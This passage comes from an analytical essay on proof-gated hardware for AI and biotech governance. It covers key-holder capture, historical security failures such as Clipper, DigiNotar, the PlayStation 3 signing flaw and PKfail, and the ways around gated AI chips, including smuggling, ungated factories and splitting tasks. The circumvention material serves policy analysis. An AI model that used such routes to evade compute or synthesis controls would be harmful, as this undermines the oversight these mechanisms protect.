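A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2. A contract could make both laboratories' chips enforce waiting, but only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A's signature has no effect, so A can't lose by signing, and neither can B.

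A contract is harder to arrange among ten laboratories. If it needs all ten signatures, any one laboratory can hold out for a better deal. If it needs only eight, each laboratory would like to be one of the two that stay outside and race. The chips must also detect racing, and they would miss it in an undeclared data centre.

Even perfect enforcement doesn't guarantee a good agreement. In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues showed that when two players can make their commitments conditional on each other's, almost any outcome can be stable as long as neither player does worse than they could ensure alone. These outcomes include cooperation, but also very lopsided agreements.

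Unbreakable contracts may also harm outsiders. Companies that fix prices face a social dilemma, since each is tempted to undercut the others, and customers benefit when the agreement collapses. A contract that no member could break would make the cartel permanent. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer with a meta-contract requiring every contract to obey local law, but "does not restrict competition" is about as hard to formalise as "does not harm humans".

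### What the parties failed to foresee

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation, and nearly all contracts are. Courts fill the gaps and can also set an agreement aside, but a machine can do these things only if somebody has given it a way to.

Suppose a company leases out a DNA synthesiser that makes only the sequences on an agreed list, and a new epidemic urgently requires a vaccine whose sequence isn't on it. If both parties want to add the vaccine, they can sign an amendment with their keys. If one of them has gone bankrupt and lost its key, the list can't be changed, much like the funds frozen in the Parity wallets. Giving an arbitrator a backup key would solve this, but it would also give thieves another key to steal. And if a rule in the lease is there to protect the public, it gives little protection when the two parties can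 easily agree to delete it.

Mistakes raise a similar problem. In 2017, a software fault on the Singapore exchange Quoine caused a trader's automated system to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the trader sued and won. The appeal court held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's when writing the trading program, since computers have no knowledge of their own. An irreversible contract would have settled the matter in a fraction of a second, before Quoine could make its case to judges.

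A court would cancel an agreement that someone signed at gunpoint, but a smart contract would accept the signature as valid. The usual remedy is a waiting period during which the signer, once safe, can cancel. This works for a lease or a large payment, but not for a command that a machine must carry out within seconds. An opponent could also abuse the right to cancel.

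## Who controls the keys and the rules

An arbitrator given a backup key to fix faulty contracts can also use it to rewrite correct ones. Every proof-gated device depends on people with powers like this. The *certification authority* is the body whose keys or decisions determine which specifications, checkers and devices are approved. It could be a government agency, a company or a committee of rivals. Omohundro suggests that organisations such as NIST could write provable contracts for common security properties, which many users would share.

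| Power | How the holder could abuse it | What happens if nobody can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving specifications | Write a rule that favours one company or country | Rules fall behind new dangers |
| Approving checkers | Approve one with a secret soundness bug | Better checkers never reach the devices |
| Approving devices | Keep a rival's machines off the market | No new supplier can enter |
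| Signing updates | Replace the rules in machines already sold | Known flaws stay in place |
| Revoking keys | Cut off an opponent's machines | Thieves keep using stolen keys |
| Granting emergency exceptions | Declare an emergency to escape the rules | A laboratory can't make an urgent vaccine |

Anyone who can sign updates can also gain most of the other powers, because an update can install a checker that accepts everything. The tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro propose for AI chips would add another power, since an agency that issued them to a whole project could also cut that project off. Much of the power that a gate takes from the machine's operator goes to the people who hold the keys, which makes them new targets for bribery and blackmail.

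### How a meta-contract limits the key holders

Suppose nine institutions jointly control the list of hazardous DNA in a country's synthesisers. A provable meta-contract in each machine could accept a new list only if it meets four conditions:

- at least seven of the nine institutions have signed it;
- its version number is higher than the current one, so that nobody can reinstall an old list;
- the institutions published it at least 30 days ago;
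- it comes with a proof that it still blocks a fixed core of known pathogens.

In symbols, the last condition is `∀x. AllowedNew(x) → ¬Core(x)`, meaning no order the new rules allow contains anything from the core. The proof limits what the signers can approve, so even all nine institutions together could not permit an order for smallpox.

A meta-contract can also compare new rules with old ones. Aarne and Petrie discuss a *ratchet* for AI chips, under which rules may only become more permissive: `∀x. AllowedOld(x) → AllowedNew(x)`. It would protect owners from later demands, such as a rule that their chips report to a government, but the authority could never tighten the rules in response to a new danger. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the aftermath of a major AI accident, when governments could ban nearly all large computations and then exempt the ones they found safe.

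Other limits are much harder to formalise. Aarne and Petrie would like to forbid rules that favour or harm particular countries, but doubt that anyone can define such rules precisely. For example, a restriction on one type of chip could look neutral but affect only the country that uses it.

Someone also has to decide who may change the meta-contract. If the core list blocks a vaccine, correcting it requires a further meta-contract with its own signers, and so on. The sequence has to end with a rule nobody can change or with people no contract governs. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the first rule-makers' public keys go into each chip during assembly. A proof can show that a later change followed the original rules, but not that the original rule-makers were the right people. A country can also replace its constitution if enough people stop following the old one, but the original keys will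 still control a sealed chip.

### Nine key holders

Suppose each of the nine institutions has a 10% chance of being corrupt when a decision comes up and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable. Corrupt institutions *capture* the system if there are enough of them to approve a change by themselves. The system is in *deadlock* if too few institutions are available. If these events are independent, the chance that at least `k` of the nine are corrupt is:

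`P(k) = Σ C(9, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(9−j), for j from k to 9`

Here `C(9, j)` is the number of ways to choose `j` institutions out of nine. Under a five-signature rule, capture requires five corrupt institutions and deadlock requires five unavailable ones, so the two are equally likely. Under a seven-signature rule, three unavailable institutions are enough for deadlock.

The last two rows of the table do not assume that the nine institutions are independent. In these rows, the institutions form three blocs of three, and each bloc can be corrupt or unavailable only as a whole.

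| Holders | Signatures required | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Nine independent | 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| Three blocs of three | 5 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three blocs of three | 7 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If key holders are independent, requiring seven signatures instead of five makes capture about 300 times less likely but deadlock about 60 times more likely. Deadlock is even more likely if corrupt institutions refuse to sign legitimate changes, which raises its probability with seven signatures from 5.3% to about 24%.

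The institutions' independence is doubtful because they share governments, suppliers and software. If there is a 1% chance that all nine use signing devices with the same back door, the chance of capture is at least 1%, however many signatures the rule requires. Aarne and Petrie also expect that a state with several votes would force its representatives to vote together.

In March 2022, thieves exploited this weakness in a real five-of-nine system and took about $620 million from Ronin, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. One company, Sky Mavis, held four of the nine keys. The holder of a fifth key had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody had withdrawn the permission. The thieves therefore got the five signatures they needed by breaking into Sky Mavis.

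The threshold can differ by action. Three signatures might be enough to suspend a device in an emergency, while loosening a rule requires seven. But then any three corrupt institutions could shut down every machine, and the chance that at least three of nine independent ones are corrupt is again 5.3%.

### DigiNotar and public logs

Web browsers have relied since the 1990s on *certificate authorities*, which sign statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept many such authorities, and any one of them can normally vouch for any site, as in a key-sharing scheme that requires only one signature. Adding authorities therefore makes the system weaker.

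In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one that covered Google's websites. Someone then used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but told nobody outside the company. The public learned of it in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of Google's genuine keys.

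Browser makers issued updates that rejected DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. But the Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request. An authority is hard to revoke when essential services depend on it, and a certification authority for AI chips or laboratory machines would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

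Google engineers responded to such failures with *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to a log, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Each log arranges its entries in a tree of cryptographic fingerprints, so about 30 fingerprints are enough to show that a certificate is among a billion others. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to carry signed promises from logs to record them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Browsers later stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

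Public certificate logs don't prevent an authority from signing a false certificate, but they make it much harder to hide one. A proof-gated device could refuse any update that doesn't appear in several independent logs, so the authority couldn't secretly send one owner different rules from everyone else. A public update may still contain a subtle flaw. A waiting period would give outsiders time to find it, but would also delay urgent repairs.

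### Clipper, TCPA and Palladium

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with legal authorisation. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that the police needed in order to recover the call's key, and the receiving chip checked this block before it would decrypt anything. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found that the check used only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, and then make strongly encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt. Few people wanted the chip, and splitting the key did little to reassure those who distrusted the government that ran both agencies. The government dropped the plan within a few years.

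A similar dispute began in 2002 over the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group that had specified a security chip for personal computers, and Palladium, Microsoft's plan to build stronger protections into Windows. That June, Ross Anderson, the Cambridge engineer who studied security modules, published the first version of his critique, *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002).

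In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) objected mainly that trusted computing would transfer control of a computer from its owner to whoever wrote its software. For example, a law firm might receive protected documents from a thousand clients and need a signed certificate from each client to move them to a rival word processor. The firm could switch the protection off, but then it couldn't open the documents. Anderson expected courts and governments to use the same machinery to delete documents remotely, and he imagined an American president with one red button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all of China's PCs.

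The IBM researcher David Safford, writing in a personal capacity, answered an early version of the critique in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He pointed out that the chip stored keys, recorded measurements of the software at start-up and replied to requests, but did not control what the computer ran. It had no list of approved software and needed no central authority, and its designers had not tried to protect it from physical attack by its owner. Safford agreed that copy protection was bad for consumers, but thought it absurd to condemn a useful tool because someone could run a bad application on it.

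Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a passive monitor. But his defence would not apply to a provable contract, which does control what a machine runs, needs somebody to approve its rules, and has to resist the machine's owner. Safford also defended only TCPA, not Palladium.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, took a position between the two. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, welcomed hardware that keeps programs apart and protects keys from viruses, and objected mainly to remote attestation. Websites at the time could request a particular browser, but users of other browsers could pretend to have it. Attestation would prevent this, so a company with market power could dictate its customers' software. Schoen's remedy was to let owners send false reports about their own machines. Owners would still learn whether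 a virus had altered their software, but no distant party could force them to use particular software. A treaty can't use this compromise, because the owner is the party that the others want to check.

Microsoft scaled Palladium back, and PCs still run software from anyone. Anderson's concern about control has proved more accurate for phones. Apple decides which apps most iPhone owners can install, and takes a commission of up to 30% on many sales. In 2019 it removed an app that showed the location of police during the Hong Kong protests, a day after criticism in Chinese state media. Apple said people had used the app to target officers. The European Union has since required Apple to allow other app stores, so legislation can weaken this kind of control, but the requirement came more than 15 years after the App Store opened.

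### Owners who attack their own devices

Copy protection attracted a different kind of opposition, from people who wanted what their own devices withheld.

- **DVD.** In 1999 programmers extracted a poorly protected key from a software DVD player and published a program that unlocked the discs. The scheme's own keys were so short that others soon calculated more of them.
- **AACS.** This successor for high-definition discs let the industry revoke keys. After someone published an important key in 2007, the industry sent legal demands to websites, and users responded by copying the key everywhere. The industry changed the key for new discs, but hackers found the replacement at about the time those discs reached the shops.
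- **PlayStation 3.** In 2010 hackers discovered that Sony had reused a number that must be fresh for every signature. A signature `s` on a message with hash `h` satisfies `s = (h + r × d) ÷ k`, where `r` is public, `d` is the secret key and `k` is the fresh number. Two signatures with the same `k` give two equations in two unknowns, so anyone could calculate Sony's signing key.

The PlayStation 3's security held for about four years, and for most of that time Sony let owners install Linux. Sony removed that option in April 2010, and the hackers who found the signing flaw said the removal had motivated them. The timing is only weak evidence that owners have less reason to attack a device when they have a legitimate way to do most things with it.

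Sony BMG, a music company, provoked its customers more directly in 2005, when some of its CDs secretly installed software on Windows computers to restrict copying. The software hid every file whose name began with `$sys$` from both the computer's owner and the owner's security software, and other malware soon used the same prefix to hide. After the security researcher Mark Russinovich exposed the software, Sony BMG recalled the discs. The company's first removal tool opened another security hole.

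Copy protection is harder than most uses of a gate because one person who unlocks a film can share it with everyone, whereas a key taken from one AI chip need not unlock any others. But the people trying to unlock AI chips could include large companies and states, which have far more money than film pirates. Designers are usually advised to give owners some benefit from a device, but this helps only if owners can't get the benefit without the restriction, and Clipper's users could.

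### Secure Boot

Making devices harder to attack would not settle who should decide what they run. Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the software that starts before a computer's operating system, illustrates this problem. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys. The hardware maker usually owns the *platform key* at the top. Anyone who holds one of the *enrolment keys* below it can change the lists of approved and revoked software.

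Since Windows 8, all Windows devices have carried the same Microsoft certificates. According to Linuxiac's *Microsoft Secure Boot Key Expiration Affects Linux Ecosystem*, many versions of Linux therefore rely on a start-up program that Microsoft has signed. Microsoft has signed it for its competitor, but a company in that position could refuse. Microsoft required makers of Windows 8 PCs to let owners turn Secure Boot off but forbade this on a line of tablets that ran a restricted version of Windows, so the same technology can leave either the owner or the supplier in charge, depending on one setting.

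In 2024 researchers at the security company Binarly reported a failure called PKfail. Someone had leaked a platform key on the software-sharing site GitHub in 2022, according to TechSpot. Manufacturers had also shipped computers with test keys from AMI, a firmware supplier, some of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) puts the number of affected products at 813. An attacker with a matching private key and access to one of those machines could make it accept malicious start-up software without breaking any hardware, because the manufacturers had failed to replace the test keys. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, points owners to a tool that replaces the keys.

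Microsoft's original certificates expired between June and October 2026. Computers without the replacements still start, but can't receive new protections for the start-up process, including updated revocation lists. This is sensible for home computers, since shutting down millions of PCs would do more harm. But if a device that enforces a treaty worked the same way, its owner could escape new rules by never installing them.

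### China, Nvidia and the search for neutral rules

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for sale to China under US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia replied that nothing in its chips would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have kill switches and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

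Nvidia's denial may have been accurate, but China had no good way to check it. The undocumented registers in Nvidia's H100 show how much an outsider would still have to trust without being able to check. An AI chip that enforced an agreement would make this problem worse, because it would contain a known mechanism for stopping the chip, and the dispute would be over who could trigger it.

FlexHEG's designers propose open designs and shared control to answer such suspicions. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* calls for a multilateral process to set the rules and for several parties to sign each update. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states justify every design choice to one another. They note that publishing a design may not reveal its flaws, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They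 suggest that each bloc could build a tamper-resistant enclosure, with one placed inside the other, or that each could build the enclosures for its rival's chips. They would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because a bloc that built its rival's processors could hide a way to disable the rival's chips.

Their basic scheme for changing rules has three parts:

- all major states or blocs must sign a new set of rules;
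- each set expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip without current rules stops;
- a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules if negotiations fail.

Requiring every state to approve new rules protects each from hostile ones, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks determine how strict the rules can be. Having the rules expire forces chip owners to install updates. If the existing rules couldn't be extended, a state that had secretly freed its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign anything. But if they could be extended, any two of three blocs could make demands of the third by threatening to withhold an extension. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter ones while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each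 state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that the state couldn't issue two conflicting approvals.

They also consider a *baseline ruleset*, which a chip would fall back on when its current rules expired. This ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights, would always permit small computations and perhaps models that an authority had already approved. It would make both deadlock and capture less harmful, but they expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

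### Authoritarian use and the lack of enforcement

A government that issued licences for AI chips could withhold them from a newspaper, a minority region or a political opponent. One partial safeguard is to let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states, so that shutting it down would require all of them to agree. Aarne and Petrie would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it out of phones and other personal devices. But that boundary is a political decision, and future governments may move it once the enforcement system exists.

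Doing without enforcement is dangerous too, if Tegmark and Omohundro are right about what advanced AI could do. Aarne and Petrie model two states that must choose between keeping an agreement and racing to build powerful AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Breaking the agreement first is a bad bet if:

`V × (1 − p) × W < 1`

Here `V` is the value of winning the race, `p` is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and `W` is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. If `V` is 1.5 and `W` is 75%, the agreement holds only if the states believe the risk of catastrophe is above 11%. If `V` is 2, the threshold rises to 33%. But if the other side detects a violation quickly and can respond at once, `W` falls towards 50%. With `V` at 2, the agreement then holds at almost any perceived risk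 of catastrophe.

The model is very simple, and leaders may disagree about every number in it, but it gives a reason to prefer chips that only supply evidence. With these chips, a side that discovers a violation can immediately stop complying, which reduces the advantage of cheating. If the chips enforced the rules themselves, a state that had secretly found a way around them could pull ahead while the chips still constrained its rivals. Chips that only supply evidence also give a government little new power to coerce, because owners can refuse to provide it, although they may face consequences for refusing.

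This reasoning fails when a single violation can do irreversible harm before anyone responds. Evidence that someone has made a deadly virus comes too late, so the case for hardware that blocks prohibited operations is much stronger for a DNA synthesiser than for an ordinary AI chip. A synthesiser's rules can also be narrower. A list of forbidden sequences gives whoever controls it some power over biology laboratories, but whoever can change the rules on every AI chip may be able to decide who uses AI at all.

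## Ways around the hardware and obstacles to deploying it

Whoever sets the rules for gated AI chips cannot control the ungated chips companies have already installed. Even if every gate worked perfectly, an attacker could use those older chips, obtain new ones without gates, or find a person to do what the gated machines block. Somebody also has to buy the gated machines, even though much of the safety they provide would benefit other people.

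### AI chips already in service

Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that about 16 million of these H100-equivalents were in operation. The total sold had tripled within a year, so roughly 13 million were new in 2025. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). At that rate, manufacturers would add another 33 million in 2026 and bring the total to more than 50 million. Practically all of this capacity is ungated.

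One percent of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 could support a serious AI programme. It amounts to 200,000 H100-equivalents, about twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Estimates of how long the chips last range from three years to nine, because they measure different things. One analyst in Fortune (2026) calculates that AI hardware stops earning enough to cover its costs after about three years, although the big cloud companies spread the cost over five or six. The chips keep working much longer. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, both while the chips still worked. At one research cluster, technicians replaced 0.36% of the A100s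 and 0.82% of the H100s per year, though those rates come from only six failed cards. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server.

The difference between the two lifetimes is a problem for enforcement. A company may sell a chip after three or four years because a newer one earns more, and the next owner could run it for another four or five. Petrie and Aarne's estimate that old chips stay useful for 2.7 to 3.9 years applies only to frontier AI.

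Once gated chips go on sale, growth would quickly shrink the ungated share of computing capacity. If capacity triples every year and every new chip has a gate, ungated chips make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two, even if nobody retires any. But an attacker needs a certain number of chips, regardless of their share of the total. Delay would add to the number of ungated chips, because while capacity triples annually, each year without gates adds twice as much ungated capacity as all earlier years combined.

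### How few chips a task needs

The same task also takes fewer chips each year. Roodman and Bye (2026) find in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips fell equally fast, a task that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 770 next year and 59 the year after.

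This overstates the effect for someone with old chips, because part of the saving comes from better hardware. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year, according to Epoch AI, and removing that gain reduces the factor of 13 to 10. The decline also slows with time. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because AI companies can charge a premium at first. One of their readers asked how much of the decline comes from companies selling at a loss, which would lower the price without reducing the number of chips needed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone account for about a threefold improvement a year, which is probably the best figure for an attacker whose hardware never changes.

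| Assumed yearly fall | Chips needed in one year | Chips needed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (cost of a benchmark score) | 770 | 59 |
| 10-fold (the same, without cheaper hardware) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4.7-fold (performance level already two years old) | 2,100 | 450 |
| 3-fold (better algorithms alone) | 3,300 | 1,100 |

All these figures concern running a finished model. The cost of training one may fall at a different rate, and training a powerful model takes far more chips than running it. But an attacker can often skip the training by downloading a released model. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer cards, which would leave those models outside the agreement.

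Bogaart and colleagues describe an isolated test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A limit on large training runs can't prevent such attacks once the model is public.

Smaller clusters are also easier to hide. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Each chip therefore accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, slightly more than an average American home. A site with 10,000 H100s needs 14 megawatts and an industrial power connection, while a site with 59 needs about 83 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

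### Making new chips without gates

A secret factory for advanced chips is unlikely, because it would take years to build and would need ASML's lithography machines. TSMC, for example, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. But a government that already has chip factories on its territory could order them to leave out the proof-checking gate, and the first ungated chips would be ready within months.

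China has the strongest motive to get around the hardware, because it already makes its own AI chips and would be unlikely to add gates that its rivals did not accept. Its AI computing capacity is still fairly small. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

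Weaker chips can still do a lot, particularly for running models. Analysts cited in Fortune (2025) argue that a larger number of older chips can often replace the latest ones, and that software updates have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally.

Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and they expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain, but doubt that this would stop the system from governing the most powerful models. That seems right for training runs that use hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is much less convincing for a released model that runs on a few dozen.

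### Smuggling

Smuggling despite export controls gives some idea of how many chips can cross a border illegally. Trade data suggest that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, close to OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2023 but only half a percent of what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The estimate could be well off because it is inferred from trade statistics.

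Court cases are firmer evidence but cover much less. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips using false paperwork. That amount is about a twentieth of the Malaysian estimate.

A gated chip needs fresh tokens, so it soon stops working if it is smuggled. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act can only reveal that a chip has moved. Gates would therefore lead smugglers to look for older, ungated chips, which work for whoever has them, and the owners of those chips could charge more.

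### People who do what a machine refuses

The protection a gate provides depends on how much better the machine is than a person at the same job. If a gate stops a drone from carrying a package across a boundary, the drone's owner can send someone in a van. For AI chips the difference is enormous. All eight billion people on Earth, each doing one calculation per second without stopping, would need about 400 million years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The difference is smaller in a laboratory, where a skilled worker can do by hand some of what an automated machine does.

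People can also give the gate false information. An auditor could vouch for training data that breaks the rules, or a clerk could register a fictitious hospital as an approved customer. Cryptocurrency thieves already take most of their money by bypassing the coded rules, although many of those thefts are computer break-ins with no insider involved.

Splitting a forbidden task into permitted parts is an old trick in banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers made several smaller deposits instead, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. A court can punish the intention behind a series of transactions, but a gate has to add up the amounts, which requires a record of all of them.

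If ten suppliers each enforce a limit of 1,000 units of some restricted material per customer per year, a customer can buy 10,000 units by ordering from all of them. An authority could prevent this by giving each customer 1,000 single-use tokens a year and having every supplier collect one per unit. The suppliers would have to check a shared register so that nobody could use a token twice, and the authority would have to make sure that nobody enrolled under two names. Both requirements reduce customers' privacy.

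Tokens don't help when there is no quantity to add up. For example, several AI agents on different machines could each write a harmless part of a harmful program, and no single gate would have enough information to detect the harmful program.

### What gates would cost their owners

Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate an extra 1–2%, or $10–20 billion a year. They think regulation could impose 5%, or $50 billion a year.

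A proof gate might slow training by about 10%, roughly as much as confidential computing does, but this may matter less than it seems. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A company that lost 10% of its capacity and grew at that rate would make up the loss in about a month. However, competitors that didn't have to install the gate would gain a month on it.

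Retrofitting means taking chips out of service. An H100 earned about $36,000 in its second year, according to figures in Fortune, so a week's interruption would cost roughly $690 per chip, or $6.9 million for a site with 10,000, not including the new parts. Owners are also short of computing power, and GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. For most existing chips, it would probably make more sense to register and inspect them until they wear out, or for governments to buy the older ones before they reach the second-hand market.

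Someone also has to bear the loss when a gate refuses a safe command. If a faulty rule stopped 100,000 H100s for a day, the owner would lose almost $10 million at the same rate of profit. A manufacturer that had to cover such losses would want the gate to approve doubtful requests, because customers would demand compensation for wrongful refusals, while correct refusals usually leave no evidence that they prevented anything. A law could protect manufacturers that install an approved rule correctly. The owners would then bear the loss, unless the authority that approved the rule had to compensate them.

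Buyers who pay for gates compete with buyers who don't, so voluntary adoption is likely to stall unless gates bring a commercial benefit, such as permission to export the chip. A legal requirement would have to cover chips that companies design for themselves as well as those they sell. Emberson attributes more than 60% of AI computing power to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s.

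### Which machines to cover first

Tegmark and Omohundro rank machines by how much damage they could do. Ranking them by how easy they are to control suggests a slightly different order, starting with machines that have short rules and can refuse safely. New DNA synthesisers that check orders against a list of known hazards meet both conditions.

New AI chips for large data centres could come next, initially with hardware that only supplies evidence. The cloud companies would have to install it, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and the largest cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to its survey of chip owners. Public researchers have already mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so inspectors could start there, though the rest would take longer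 to find.

Drones and vehicles should probably not get the hardware until engineers have verified their fallbacks. Consumer graphics cards would come last, if at all, because there are so many of them and a gate in every home computer would give governments a great deal of power.

### The 2026 calls to slow AI down

Political interest in controlling the speed of AI development grew in 2026. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Provable hardware could be one of those tools.

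In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

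Evaluators inside a company could enforce most of this without special chips. Hardware would become useful if companies or countries didn't trust one another's evaluators, but it would have to act quickly. An order to stop a training run would take effect within 8 days with the weekly tokens described earlier, but could take 97 days with quarterly tokens, which is longer than the waiting period.

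David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios (2026) in *AI leaders beg*. The worry applies to gated hardware too, since Nvidia could afford certification far more easily than a new chipmaker could. Exempting small computations and publishing the gate's design for anyone to use would help, but neither would stop a dominant company from influencing the rules. Whether or not the gates would work, requiring them would take political support, and a presidential adviser has already attacked a plan that doesn't include them.

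### How well the advocates' replies hold up

Advocates of gated hardware answer that even partial coverage raises an attacker's costs. The evidence supports this, but the benefit shrinks with time. Suppose gates made computing power ten times as expensive for an attacker. If better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of three each year, they would cancel the increase in about two years, or in about eleven months if the 13-fold figure applied. The delay helps only if defenders use it to repair software, prepare vaccines or install more gates.

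Another reply is that a few bottlenecks matter most, and the evidence for this is strong in the case of training the largest models. By Epoch AI's central estimates, five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 40% of the capacity in operation. The manufacture of advanced chips is even more concentrated. This concentration helps very little against attacks that use a downloaded model. The bottleneck then has to be the machine that does the damage, such as a DNA synthesiser, and a purely digital attack may not need such a machine.

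Advocates also expect AI to make verified replacements cheap. It has already done so for some software and chip designs, but distributing the replacements is slower. GLM 5.3 broke into Firefox by studying security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The delay is worse for a verified gate, because a factory needs months to make the chips and someone must then install them in each machine.
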